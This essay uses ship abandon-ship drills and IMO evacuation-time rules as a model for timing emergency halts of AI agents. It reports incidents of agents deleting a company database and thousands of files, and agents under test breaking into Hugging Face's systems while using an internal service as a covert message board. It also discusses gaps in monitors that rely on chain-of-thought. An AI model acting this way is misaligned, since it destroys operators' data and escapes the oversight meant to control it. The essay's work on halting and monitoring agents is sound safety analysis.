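# Timed abandon-ship drills as a model for testing emergency halts of AI agents

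## What the ship rules require, and what halting an AI agent means

An abandon-ship drill is a rehearsal for leaving a ship in an emergency. An alarm sounds, everyone goes to an assigned place, crew members take up their duties from a posted list (the muster list), and some of them prepare and lower a lifeboat. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) makes these drills compulsory. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, keeps the treaty up to date. Chapter III, which covers life-saving equipment and drills, also requires that passenger ships be able to launch their lifeboats and liferafts, fully loaded, within 30 minutes.

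People who run AI agents have a loosely similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions (sending an email, changing a file, moving money) as well as produce text. An operator may one day have to stop hundreds of agents quickly, and one who has never tried it has little reason to be confident that it will work. Could a timed drill modeled on the ship drills test whether operators can halt their agents, or return to an earlier version, within a fixed time?

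The 24-hour limit for ship drills comes from two separate SOLAS rules, one for crews and one for passengers, and IMO replaced the passenger rule in 2015. The 30-minute limit applies to the ship's equipment, and no drill has to empty the ship in that time. Anyone who copies the common summary, "drill within 24 hours, everyone off in 30 minutes", is therefore copying a rule that SOLAS does not contain.

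### From the Titanic to the monthly drill

The drill requirement is about seventy years older than the time limit. The Titanic carried too few lifeboats for everyone on board, and 1,503 people died when it sank in 1912. The United Kingdom then called a conference of maritime nations, and 13 countries signed the first SOLAS convention on 20 January 1914. According to IMO's *Surviving disaster* (2000), a background paper on life-saving at sea, one article of that convention barred a ship from carrying more people than its lifeboats could hold. Another gave each crew member special duties in an emergency. The convention also required crews to muster at their boat and fire stations, and then to drill, at least once a fortnight. To muster is to gather people at assigned places so that someone can count and instruct them.

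The First World War kept the 1914 convention from taking effect as planned, although individual countries adopted many of its provisions. New versions followed in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974, and the 1974 convention, much amended, is still in force. The 1974 convention's original drill rule is preserved in a schedule to a South African statute, acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951). It required passenger-ship crews to muster for boat and fire drill weekly "when practicable", and cargo-ship crews to do so at least once a month. Cargo-ship crews also had to muster within 24 hours of leaving a port where more than 25% of the crew had changed.

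### The two 24-hour rules

The crew rule took its modern form in IMO's *Resolution MSC.47(66)* (1996), which replaced all of Chapter III. Under regulation 19, every crew member must take part in at least one abandon-ship drill and one fire drill each month. If more than 25% of the crew have not taken part in these drills on that ship in the previous month, the crew must drill within 24 hours of leaving port.

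The 1974 wording required an extra muster only when more than 25% of the crew was replaced at one port. Suppose a cargo ship with a crew of 20 replaced four people at one port and four more at the next, a week later, with no drill in between. The old rule required no extra muster, though eight of the 20 might never have drilled on the ship. The present rule counts those eight, and would also count a long-serving cook who was ill on the day of the last drill. A sailor who joined yesterday after twenty years on sister ships also counts as undrilled, because the rule disregards experience on other ships. An engineer who has practised stopping one company's agents, and now works for another, would be in much the same position.

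When a ship enters service for the first time, after a major modification, or when a new crew comes aboard, the drills must take place before the ship sails. National authorities may accept equivalent arrangements for classes of ship that cannot practicably do this. For drills due within 24 hours of departure, the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 71 Amendment 1*, guidance updated in May 2025, makes allowance for crews that cannot practically hold full drills in time. They should at least muster within the 24 hours, receive instruction in their emergency duties and in how to abandon ship, and hold the full drills as soon as circumstances permit.

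The passenger rule covers voyages on which passengers are due to be aboard for more than 24 hours. Until the end of 2014, the ship had to muster them within 24 hours of boarding, so it could spend its first night at sea with passengers who had never been shown where to go. IMO changed this after the cruise ship Costa Concordia was lost in 2012, as IMO's *SOLAS amendments on passenger musters, enclosed spaces and RO Code* records. The wording in force since 1 January 2015, printed in IMO's *SOLAS Consolidated Edition 2014 Supplement* (2014), requires ships to muster newly embarked passengers "prior to or immediately upon departure". The rule still mentions 24 hours, but only as the length of the voyage, which probably helps explain why people still repeat the old deadline.

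Regulation 30 also requires every passenger ship to hold an abandon-ship drill and a fire drill each week. The whole crew need not take part every week, as long as each member still does the monthly drills required by regulation 19, according to the text reproduced in the Nautical Institute's *SOLAS onboard drill requirements*. Passengers "shall be strongly encouraged to attend" but don't have to. A passenger ship can therefore satisfy every drill rule in Chapter III without its passengers rehearsing any part of an evacuation beyond the muster at departure.

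### Thirty minutes to launch the boats

IMO's *Resolution MSC.6(48)* (1983) introduced the 30-minute limit as part of a new Chapter III, which came into force on 1 July 1986. Most of the other rules in that revision were requirements for equipment. Lifeboats had to have engines and at least a partial cover. Crews had to be able to launch survival craft (lifeboats and liferafts) from a ship leaning 20 degrees to either side, up from 15 in the earlier text. The 30-minute rule is also a design requirement. It determines how many boats, launching cranes and boarding places a passenger ship needs, and how close together in time they must be able to work.

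Under the present text of regulation 21, the survival craft needed for everyone on board "shall be capable of being launched", with all their occupants and gear inside, within 30 minutes of the abandon-ship signal. This is a requirement about what the ship must be able to do. The same 1996 resolution lists what each abandon-ship drill must include, but sets no time limit for any item. The crew must lower at least one lifeboat at each drill and, as a general rule, put each lifeboat into the water with its assigned operating crew aboard at least once every three months. SOLAS never requires a drill in which all the boats leave the ship full, so no drill under it can measure the 30 minutes directly.

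Under the 1996 text, the 30 minutes ran from the abandon-ship signal. IMO's *Resolution MSC.216(82)* (2006) added "after all persons have been assembled, with lifejackets donned" to the end of the sentence, with effect from 1 July 2008. The resolution gives no reason for the addition, so it is hard to tell whether IMO meant to move the start of the clock or only to spell out what designers already assumed. Under the current text, the time people take to get out of bed, find their lifejackets and reach their stations does not count towards the 30 minutes. IMO deals with that time in a separate calculation of evacuation time.

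This makes more sense given that a ship has two signals. The general emergency alarm, seven or more short blasts and then a long one, only calls people to their muster stations. The order to abandon ship comes separately, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency lets the master (the ship's captain) give it by a signal or by word of mouth. Its guidance also asks crews to tell passengers that the alarm does not mean "abandon ship". Suppose a fire starts at 01:40 and the alarm sounds at 02:00. The last passenger reaches a muster station, in a lifejacket, at 02:35, and the master gives the order at 02:50. The ship complies with regulation 21 if it can launch its last full boat by 03:20, which is 30 minutes after the order and 100 minutes after the fire began.

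National law can come closer to the popular version. Section 111 of the Government of Canada's *Life Saving Equipment Regulations* (2006) requires every passenger ship to have a procedure for safely evacuating everyone on board within 30 minutes of the abandon-ship signal, and it does not mention assembling first. But the section does not order a crew to carry out that procedure while being timed.

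The rules on drills also apply to more ships than the rules on survival craft. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1676 A2*, a British notice on life-saving equipment, lists the parts of Chapter III that apply to ships built before July 1998 as well as to newer ones. The list includes regulations 19 and 30, on drills, but not regulation 21, on survival craft. The survival craft on older ships mostly fall under the rules in force when the ships were built. For ships built after the 1983 revision took effect, those rules include an earlier wording of the 30-minute requirement. An authority can ask every crew to start practising next month, but rebuilding the boat decks of old ships is a much larger demand.

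The 30-minute limit measures how fast the equipment can work. Some people take it to mean that a ship must stay afloat for 30 minutes after an accident. IMO calls this reading erroneous and says nobody could guarantee that, because the damage a ship will suffer can't be known in advance. The time people have to leave depends on the damage to the hull, and a ship that meets the rule can still sink in 20 minutes.

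Making AI operators stop all their agents in a live, timed exercise would go beyond what SOLAS requires of ships. It would combine the regular practice in regulation 19 with the time limit in regulation 21, which the convention keeps separate. That may well be reasonable, because stopping software for a test endangers far fewer people than lowering full lifeboats. But the long record of ship drills is much weaker evidence about timed, full-scale tests than about regular practice.

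### Four things that "stopping the AI" can mean

Suppose an online shop uses AI agents to handle refunds. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. An agent reads the message, looks up the order, decides that the shop's policy allows a refund, tells a payment company to send the money, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. At busy times, 200 of these agents run at once. One morning the shop switches to a new version of the model, and some agents begin paying refunds that no customer requested.

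"Stop it" could now mean any of four operations:

- **Halting** means stopping the agents that are running, so that they take no further actions. If the shop's screen shows all 200 agents as stopped while a queue of their payment instructions is still going out, the shop has not finished halting them.
- **Withdrawal** means removing a released model from its users. The company that developed the model might do this for all its customers, the shop among them. It prevents new use, but jobs already under way may carry on unless someone halts those too.
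- **Rollback** means returning to an earlier model version or an earlier system state. The shop could put last week's version back to work, or restore its order database to a copy from before the switch.
- **Undoing** means reversing what the agents have already done: getting the money back, and writing to the customers who received a wrong email.

People often confuse rolling back with undoing, perhaps because "roll back" sounds like it covers both. Restoring last week's model changes what the agents do next but doesn't reverse any wrong refunds. Restoring the database can make things worse, because it erases that morning's refunds from the shop's records but not from the banks', and the shop loses its list of whom to ask for the money. Undoing the refunds also depends on the customers, who may refuse to pay, and some will have spent the money. A rollback drill doesn't test how much of the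 damage the shop could reverse.

Halting also does not imply the other three. If the shop halts its 200 agents and does nothing else, the next complaint may start agent number 201 on the faulty version. If the shop instead rolls back without halting them, new complaints go to last week's version, but the 200 agents already running finish their work on the faulty one. A promise to "shut the system down within ten minutes" is therefore hard to test until the operator says which operation it means.

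### Which clock to run

The start of the clock matters as much as it does at sea. Here is the shop's bad morning with times attached:

- 09:00: the new version goes live.
- 09:04: the first wrong refund appears in the payment log.
- 09:30: the payment company sends its first batch of refunds to the banks. The shop can no longer cancel them.
- 09:36: an employee notices.
- 09:50: a manager with the authority to do so orders a halt, with the engineers already at their desks.
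- 09:56: the last agent issues its last refund.

The halt took six minutes if counted as in regulation 21, from the order and with everyone at their stations. That measurement is useful because it shows whether the stopping mechanism works, but it leaves out most of the incident. A more demanding measure is the *halt time*, which runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last action of the last affected agent. Here it is 52 minutes, from 09:04 to 09:56. The clock starts at the 09:04 log entry, even though nobody was looking at the log, because a test should also expose delays in noticing trouble.

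The *time to harm* runs from the same first sign to damage that cannot be undone. If the shop treats money that has reached the banks as gone, that is 26 minutes, from 09:04 to 09:30. The halt came 26 minutes too late. A faster mechanism could not have prevented the harm, even one that stopped all 200 agents instantly, because the manager gave the order 20 minutes after the first batch reached the banks. IMO's warning about ships that must "float for 30 minutes" applies here with little change. An operator can limit its own halt time and train its staff to meet that limit, but the time to harm depends on the payment company's timetable and on what the agents are doing.

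Even a fast halt can leave work half-finished. Each refund agent first pays the customer and then marks the order as refunded. If the shop stops an agent between those two steps, the order looks unrefunded, and the next employee who opens it may pay the customer again. A *safe state* is a condition in which the stopped system, and whatever depends on it, does no further damage. The shop reaches it only when someone has found and corrected the half-finished orders. A *live drill* operates the real stopping mechanism on running systems, just as a ship's crew lowers a real boat instead of talking through the procedure in a meeting room. The shop's first live drill will interrupt some real customers' refunds, so somebody has to work out the safe state before it begins.

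## Setting the time limit

The 30 minutes in SOLAS cover only the last part of leaving a ship. IMO has a separate calculation for the whole evacuation, from the alarm to the last boat in the water, and recommends that designers do it early, while they can still widen a staircase. This calculation is a more useful guide to choosing a limit for AI agents than regulation 21, because it bases the limit on the danger rather than the equipment.

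### How IMO calculates an evacuation

The method is in IMO's *Revised Guidelines on Evacuation Analysis for New and Existing Passenger Ships* (2016). SOLAS has required such an analysis for new ro-ro passenger ships (ferries that vehicles drive on and off) since 2002. It also requires one for other passenger ships built from 2020 onwards, if they carry more than 36 passengers. The calculation divides the evacuation into stages:

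- R, the response time, runs from the alarm until a passenger has accepted the situation and starts moving towards an assembly station, which is another name for a muster station.
- T, the travel time, is how long everyone on board takes to get from wherever they were to the assembly stations.
- E + L, the embarkation and launching time, is how long it takes to put everyone into the survival craft and the craft into the water. It starts at the abandon-ship signal, once everyone has assembled in a lifejacket.

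A ship passes if it meets two conditions:

1.25 × (R + T) + 2/3 × (E + L) ≤ n

E + L ≤ 30 minutes

The limit n is 60 minutes for ro-ro passenger ships. For other passenger ships, it is 60 minutes with up to three main vertical zones, the sections into which fire-resisting walls divide a ship, and 80 minutes with more than three. The 30-minute cap on E + L comes from regulation 21.

The factor of 1.25 is a safety margin for whatever the calculation leaves out. IMO counts only two-thirds of the embarkation and launching time because it assumes that the other third overlaps with the earlier stages, with crews already filling boats while the last passengers are on the stairs. This is a little odd, since IMO defines embarkation as starting only when everyone has assembled.

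A ferry at night might have a response time of 10 minutes and need 30 minutes for embarkation and launching. If travel takes 22 minutes, the total is 1.25 × 32 + 20 = 60, and the ferry just passes. If travel takes 24 minutes, the total is 1.25 × 34 + 20 = 62.5, and it fails. But if the stages followed one another and each took exactly as long as the designer calculated, the ferry that passed would need 10 + 22 + 30 = 62 minutes, two more than its limit.

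IMO's worked example, a hypothetical cruise ship at night, comes out well below 60 minutes. The slowest route, from cabins on deck 5 up to the assembly station on deck 8, takes about 190 seconds in ideal conditions. The designer multiplies this by 2.3, to correct for simplifications and for crew members walking against the flow, and gets 7 minutes 18 seconds. With R at 10 minutes and E + L at 30, the formula gives a total of 41 minutes 38 seconds. Only about nine of those minutes come from the ship's layout, because IMO prescribes the 10 minutes for a night-time response (5 by day), and designers must assume the 30 minutes when they have no trial, simulation or manufacturer's data.

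For more complicated ships, the IMO prefers a simulation that represents each passenger individually. The designer normally runs it at least 500 times for each scenario, including scenarios with a main staircase out of use or with extra people arriving from a neighbouring zone. The designer then uses the evacuation time that 95% of the runs stay below in the worst scenario.

Both methods assume that passengers meet no smoke, that the ship neither rolls nor leans, and that the crew members who help are already in position when the alarm sounds. IMO says the aim is to compare a ship with a benchmark, not to simulate an actual emergency. Nearly all the data came from buildings, although the simulated response times draw on sea trials. A pass is therefore decent evidence that the stairs are wide enough, but much weaker evidence that a given crew could empty the ship in an hour.

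The 60- and 80-minute limits come from an analysis of fire risk. IMO started from how long a fire leaves people to get off and required the evacuation to fit within that time, rather than timing some competent crews and rounding up. This approach is the part most worth copying. A new ship that fails needs a different layout, while the owner of an existing ship that fails should at least improve its procedures, signs and crew preparation.

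### Time needed and time available

Fire engineers use the same comparison for buildings. In *Estimating Safe Available Egress Time From Fires*, Cooper (1981) wrote that people are safe if the time they need to get out is no longer than the time available before conditions become hazardous. Cooper, who worked at the US National Bureau of Standards, modelled the available time. Hot smoke collects under the ceiling in a layer that thickens downwards. The available time ends when the smoke comes within 1 to 1.5 metres of the floor, or when it gets hot enough to injure people.

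The time available for escape differs from place to place. In one of Cooper's illustrations, people have at least two minutes in the room where the fire starts and at least four in the corridor outside. Researchers at the time could not predict well how a growing fire becomes fully developed, so Cooper assumed that the change happens at once. This assumption gives a low estimate of the available time, which is safer than a high one.

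Australia's construction code has a similar rule for certain fire scenarios that designers model. *NCC 2019 Volume One* (2019), from the Australian Building Codes Board (ABCB), requires the available time to be greater than the time required. The code counts available time from ignition, while Cooper counts it from detection and alarm. If an alarm goes off three minutes after ignition and the room becomes deadly ten minutes after ignition, people have ten minutes by the code's measure and seven by Cooper's. Either measure works as long as the time required is counted from the same moment. A designer who compares the ten minutes available from ignition with eight minutes of walking has left out the three minutes before the alarm, and will approve a room that people can't leave in time.

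The refund shop would make the same mistake if it compared its 26-minute time to harm with its six-minute halt time. The 26 minutes start at the first wrong refund, but the six minutes start at the manager's order.

The time people need is often harder to estimate than it looks. Purser (2003) points out in *ASET And RSET* that both the required and the available time consist of several stages. An engineer can measure how fast people walk, but it is harder to estimate how long they spend wondering whether the alarm is real. Kuligowski, Gwynne and colleagues find that evacuation models represent human behaviour only to a limited extent, mainly because nobody has a comprehensive account of how people in a fire decide what to do. Anyone estimating a halt time will have the same trouble with the minutes a manager spends deciding.

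### The same sum for agents

The halt time for AI agents also divides into stages:

- Detection runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until someone who can act on it knows about it.
- Decision runs from then until someone orders the halt.
- Spread is the time the stop command takes to reach every affected agent.
- Completion is the time until the last action already under way has finished.

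The requirement is then

detection + decision + spread + completion < time to harm

For the refund shop, detection took 32 minutes, decision took 14, and spread and completion together took 6. The total was 52 minutes, compared with 26.

IMO's formula counts time from when the alarm sounds, so it excludes detection and the decision to sound the alarm. An operator who adapted the formula to agents term by term would therefore leave out what may be the slowest stages.

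An invented case shows how much delays in stopping agents can matter. A company runs 400 agents, and each takes two irreversible actions a minute, such as sending a message to a customer, for a total of 800 a minute. A fault then affects all the agents at once. The company needs 10 minutes to notice, 30 to decide, 1 to get the stop command to every agent, and 4 for the actions under way to finish. Alternatively, it could pause the agents as soon as it notices something and investigate afterwards.

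| Stage | Minutes, investigating first | Actions | Minutes, pausing first | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 8,000 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Decision | 30 | 24,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread | 1 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Completion | 4 | 3,200 | 4 | 3,200 |
| Total | 45 | 36,000 | 15 | 12,000 |

(The totals are slightly too high, because some agents will stop before the last four minutes are over.)

Pausing first saves 24,000 of the 36,000 actions and requires no new technology. Making the stop command instant, which is probably where an engineer would start, would save only 800.

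Pausing first means that false alarms also stop the agents. If each investigation takes half an hour, one false alarm a day keeps them idle for about 2% of the time. Most companies could accept that, but it would be a bad choice for agents that, say, assign ambulances to emergency calls, where the pause itself can kill someone. Pausing first makes sense only if the paused system is in a safe state, or can at least stay paused for half an hour without doing damage.

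The case also shows a difficulty with the idea of a time to harm. At 800 irreversible actions a minute, the first happens within a tenth of a second, too soon for any halt to prevent it. When harm builds up gradually, the operator has to decide how much is tolerable and calculate the limit from that. If the company could apologise for 4,000 wrong messages but not for more, its limit is 4,000 ÷ 800 = 5 minutes. Even pausing first fails, because it takes 15 minutes, 10 of them for detection alone.

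The company could look for a faster way to notice trouble, or it could run fewer agents. With 100 agents, the rate falls to 200 actions a minute and the limit rises to 20 minutes, which the company can meet by pausing first. In practice, the company is more likely to double its agents to 800, which cuts the limit to two and a half minutes, without anyone recalculating it. IMO's method avoids this problem by using the maximum number of people the ship's certificate allows, however many are booked in a given week. An operator can do much the same by setting a maximum number of agents and calculating the limit for that number.

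It also seems wise for the operator to add a safety margin, but there is little reason to think that 1.25 is the right one, since IMO chose it to cover gaps in a model of people walking through a ship. The 95% rule applies better to AI agents. If the company usually notices a fault in 10 minutes but needs 90 on a Sunday night, it should plan for 90.

### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

In August 2026, OpenAI published time targets for pausing its own agents, a month after some of them had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine the agents' actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors flag concerning activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary,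 the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes planned infrastructure that would automatically end an evaluation if the paged staff do not respond within "a short period of time", but does not specify how long. OpenAI is also developing tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or type of test. On 2 September it told two members of the US Congress that it was building automated shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The end goal is a fully autonomous procedure for severe cases, but at that point automatic termination was not yet in place and people still did the pausing.

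For models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, the targets cover all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the models use tools. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Astra was still unreleased, so these uses were OpenAI's own workloads, not agents run by customers. The targets would not protect the refund shop even if its agents ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

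The scheme's best feature is that responders who are still unsure after 30 minutes must pause the agents by default. The agents therefore can't keep running indefinitely while responders argue about what the alert means, though pausing first would stop them sooner.

It has gaps as a limit on halt time, though. The two periods add up to an hour before anyone has to pause anything, and the invented company would send 48,000 messages in that hour. OpenAI gives no figure for spread or completion. The words "aim" and "expect" also commit OpenAI to less than a rule would. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures require an immediate pause, and anyone judging a drill would want to know which version the staff on duty follow.

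The clock's starting point is a bigger problem. OpenAI counts from when its monitors flag the activity, which may be long after the first detectable sign. If the monitors miss the activity, the clock never starts. They rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the risk and said the company had designed its training to reduce it.

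### When 30 minutes is short enough

In April 2026 Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent did this with a single instruction to Railway, which hosted the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives Crane's account, including the 30-hour outage that followed.

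Nobody reads an alert, understands it and orders a halt in nine seconds. An automatic halt would not necessarily have done better, because the damage came from a single instruction. Halting the agent after it sent that instruction would have been too late, and there was little to react to before then.

A deletion that goes file by file can be stopped partway. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the pace was steady, an automatic stop after 10 seconds would have saved about nine-tenths of them. A person who was watching might have saved half, but a team that used its full 30 minutes to raise an alert and 30 more to consider it would have saved none.

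Railway restored PocketOS's data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), although PocketOS's first contacts with Railway had suggested that the data was gone. The lasting damage was therefore the outage. Such cases make a time to harm harder to estimate, because even the people involved may not know at first what they can undo. It seems safer to treat a loss as final unless the operator has already practised recovering from it.

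Railway's response to the deletion is more useful for setting limits than the nine seconds are. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds. The agent used a different route, meant for programs, that deleted data immediately. Railway has now added the 48-hour delay to that route too. This increases the time to harm for this kind of deletion from seconds to two days, even though nobody has become faster at stopping agents. An hour-long response on OpenAI's pattern would use about 2% of that time. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Closed doors similarly delay harm in a fire, and Cooper expected the amount of smoke that leaks past them to be a main factor in how long people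 have in the next room.

For slower harms, 30 minutes can be ample. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems over about two days, from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, even the full hour would have left plenty of time. This is the company's own judgement about a case it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one. But it does suggest that slow intrusions call for faster detection, and that cutting minutes from the decision would achieve very little.

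An operator whose agents take several kinds of action will therefore need several time limits. The refund shop's agents mark orders as refunded, which an employee can correct at any time. They also send emails, which can't be recalled after a few seconds. No drill will make the staff fast enough to stop those emails, so the shop would do better to hold each one in an outbox for a while before sending it.

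A timed halt clearly makes sense only for the refunds, and even there 26 minutes is the wrong limit. Suppose the payment company sends a batch to the banks every half hour. The first wrong refund came at 09:04, just after a batch had gone. If it had come at 09:29, the time to harm would have been one minute. The shop could get a dependable limit of 60 minutes by asking the payment company to hold every refund for an hour. Its 52-minute halt would then pass. If the shop added IMO's 25% to detection and decision, the total would be 1.25 × 46 + 6 = 63.5 minutes, and the halt would fail.

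## Deciding who may order the stop, and on what evidence

At the refund shop, 14 minutes passed between an employee noticing the wrong refunds and a manager ordering a halt. Part of that time probably went on working out what was wrong, and the rest may have gone on finding someone who was allowed to stop 200 agents on a busy morning. On a ship, who may give the order is decided before sailing and written on a sheet posted on the wall.

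### The muster list and the master

The master is responsible for the muster list and must keep it up to date. The list gives each crew member a duty and describes every emergency signal and what people should do when they hear it. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency asks that each person have only one duty, as far as practicable, or one set of duties within a single emergency party. An officer counting passengers on an upper deck can't also start a pump at the bottom of the ship. In case key people are injured, the list must name substitutes or state who is next in line. On passenger ships, the key people who would leave last should not be assigned to the boats likely to leave first.

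When the general alarm sounds, people gather and the crew take up their assigned duties. If the danger turns out to be small, everyone goes back to what they were doing. Only the master can give the order to abandon ship, and it has to reach everyone on board, including emergency parties in remote places. It makes sense to reserve this order to one person because abandoning ship is dangerous and hard to reverse, and sailors who are lowering the boats can't also fight a fire. But everyone on board then depends on the master to give the order in time.

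### Sixty-nine minutes on the Costa Concordia

On 13 January 2012, the cruise ship Costa Concordia struck rocks off the Italian island of Giglio with 4,229 people on board. The Italian Marine Casualties Investigative Body's report, *Cruise Ship Costa Concordia*, puts the impact at 21:45:07. The bridge team knew by 21:51 that the situation was serious. The general alarm sounded at 22:33:26, and the order to abandon ship came at 22:54:10, 69 minutes after the impact. Thirty-two people died, including two who were still missing when the investigators reported.

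The master had enough evidence to act. By 22:01 he knew that three adjoining compartments had flooded, and the investigators consider the violent flooding of two enough to justify abandoning ship. He gave the order 53 minutes later. The crew lowered the first lifeboats within about a minute of the order, so the decision took up almost all of the 69 minutes.

The delay also made the evacuation harder because the ship kept leaning further over. It was leaning roughly 15 to 20 degrees when the order came, close to the most that survival craft are required to handle, and about 40 degrees at midnight. Many of the people still on board by then had to climb down one of two ladders or wait for a helicopter.

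The company's written procedure for a hull breach may not have helped. The investigators list ten of its steps, including checking the damage, identifying the flooded compartments, notifying the coast guard and the company, consulting the damage plan, and sending a team. The general alarm is ninth. The master was free to depart from this sequence, and the investigators blame him for ignoring the procedures, not the procedures themselves. Still, an officer who followed the steps in order would have done a lot of investigating before calling any passengers to muster stations.

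The muster list assigned nobody to 36 of the 69 liferafts, and 18 of the 52 people it assigned to lifeboats had no valid certificate for handling them. During the emergency, the officer who should have advised the master on stability went below to inspect the damage instead. The same officer was supposed to activate the damage control plan, which nobody used.

Many passengers had never practised going to their stations. The ship had held a passenger drill on leaving Savona, where the cruise began, but it took on more passengers at every later port. The company showed these passengers a safety video in their cabins but did not muster them. The investigators say the ship should have mustered them within 24 hours of leaving each port. The ship left Civitavecchia, the last stop, at 19:18 and hit the rocks less than two and a half hours later, when the deadline for mustering the passengers who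 had boarded there was still more than 21 hours away.

People ashore could have pressed the master to act. The company's emergency contact spoke to him on and off from 21:57 to 23:14 and never urged him to plan for abandoning ship. The master, however, had played down the damage until 22:27. Experts working for the court still concluded that the company should have urged him to evacuate at once, according to DW's *Report spreads shipwreck blame* (2012), which relies on extracts leaked to an Italian newspaper. At 22:21 the emergency contact telephoned a manager he thought was head of the crisis organisation, but the company's procedure gave that role to someone else. The crisis committee formed at 23:00, after the order to abandon ship. The coast guard at Livorno eventually pressed the master to act. It had learned of the trouble from the police, who had heard about it from a passenger's mother.

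A muster list provides substitutes for people who can't act. It is much harder to plan for a master who is on the bridge, uninjured and well informed, but doesn't give the order. This master had chosen to sail so close to the island, which probably made the order harder to give, since evacuating meant admitting how badly that choice had gone. An engineer who has just installed a faulty model version is in a similar but milder position, and shouldn't be the only person able to halt the model.

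### From an alert to a halt at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved agents under test, not deployed products. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had turned some safeguards off to do so. Its technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct the response:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders link it to one of the hacking evaluations and find that its agents are using an internal service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required.
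- **5 July:** The same service, which supplies the agents with software packages, has failed overnight. Responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI takes it offline.
- **7 July:** Hacking evaluations resume, with a rebuilt service.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and block it from running again. During the investigation, staff realise that the agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in.
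- **23 July:** Staff report that they have shut down all workloads using the main model's family.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- **29 July:** OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which the earlier shutdown had missed.

The decision to halt the evaluation came about 23 days after the first alert in the list, and shutting down the last checkpoint took another nine days. The slow shutdown matters because an overlooked model can keep doing damage. But a faster shutdown would not have protected Hugging Face, because the break-in happened at least a week before anyone ordered the halt.

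The decision took even longer, about eight weeks, if counted from May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, a month before the June alert, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

A halt on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing two days later. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet through another flaw. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. An earlier halt might have ended the same way if testing had resumed as quickly.

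The Costa Concordia's master had both the evidence and the authority to order the ship abandoned. At OpenAI, the responders had seen the message board in June, but what they knew had apparently not reached their leaders by early July. OpenAI now plans to define which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, and to clarify who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. This suggests that the rules on both points were not clear enough in June.

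The responders knew enough on 27 June to justify at least a pause. But during a hacking test, people can easily take a hacking alarm as a sign that the test is working. Staff who run such tests need to agree beforehand on a description of what the agents should *not* be doing, or they can explain away almost any alert.

### How often authority is what's missing

Two well-documented failures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Perez had two language models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 incidents using fixed rules, and settled disagreements by a procedure written in advance. Excluding incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

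In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Perez divided these 972 incidents according to what had gone wrong:

| Why there was no stop | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped the system but didn't | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

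Of the 241 stops that happened, only 32 came from a cutoff built into the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers made the other 209.

Gaps in authority were about four times as common as gaps in technology overall, but this does not show that authority matters more for AI agents. The database is mostly about things like deepfakes, defamation and biased scoring, and Perez's rules classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms as gaps in authority. Among agentic systems, the result was reversed, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so the study provides very little evidence about agents that pay refunds.

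"Authority" also has a broader meaning here than it does on a ship. The authority Perez found missing was often a court's or regulator's power to make a company stop. The refund shop needs nobody's permission to halt its own agents. Its failure, like the Costa Concordia's, belongs with the 340 cases in which someone had a way to stop and didn't use it. Drills are probably best suited to reducing failures of this kind.

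The exact numbers are uncertain. The two models' answers matched on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible only about 60% of the time. Perez also notes that a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported, so the true share of dangerous situations that somebody stops is probably higher than 20%.

### One commander or many

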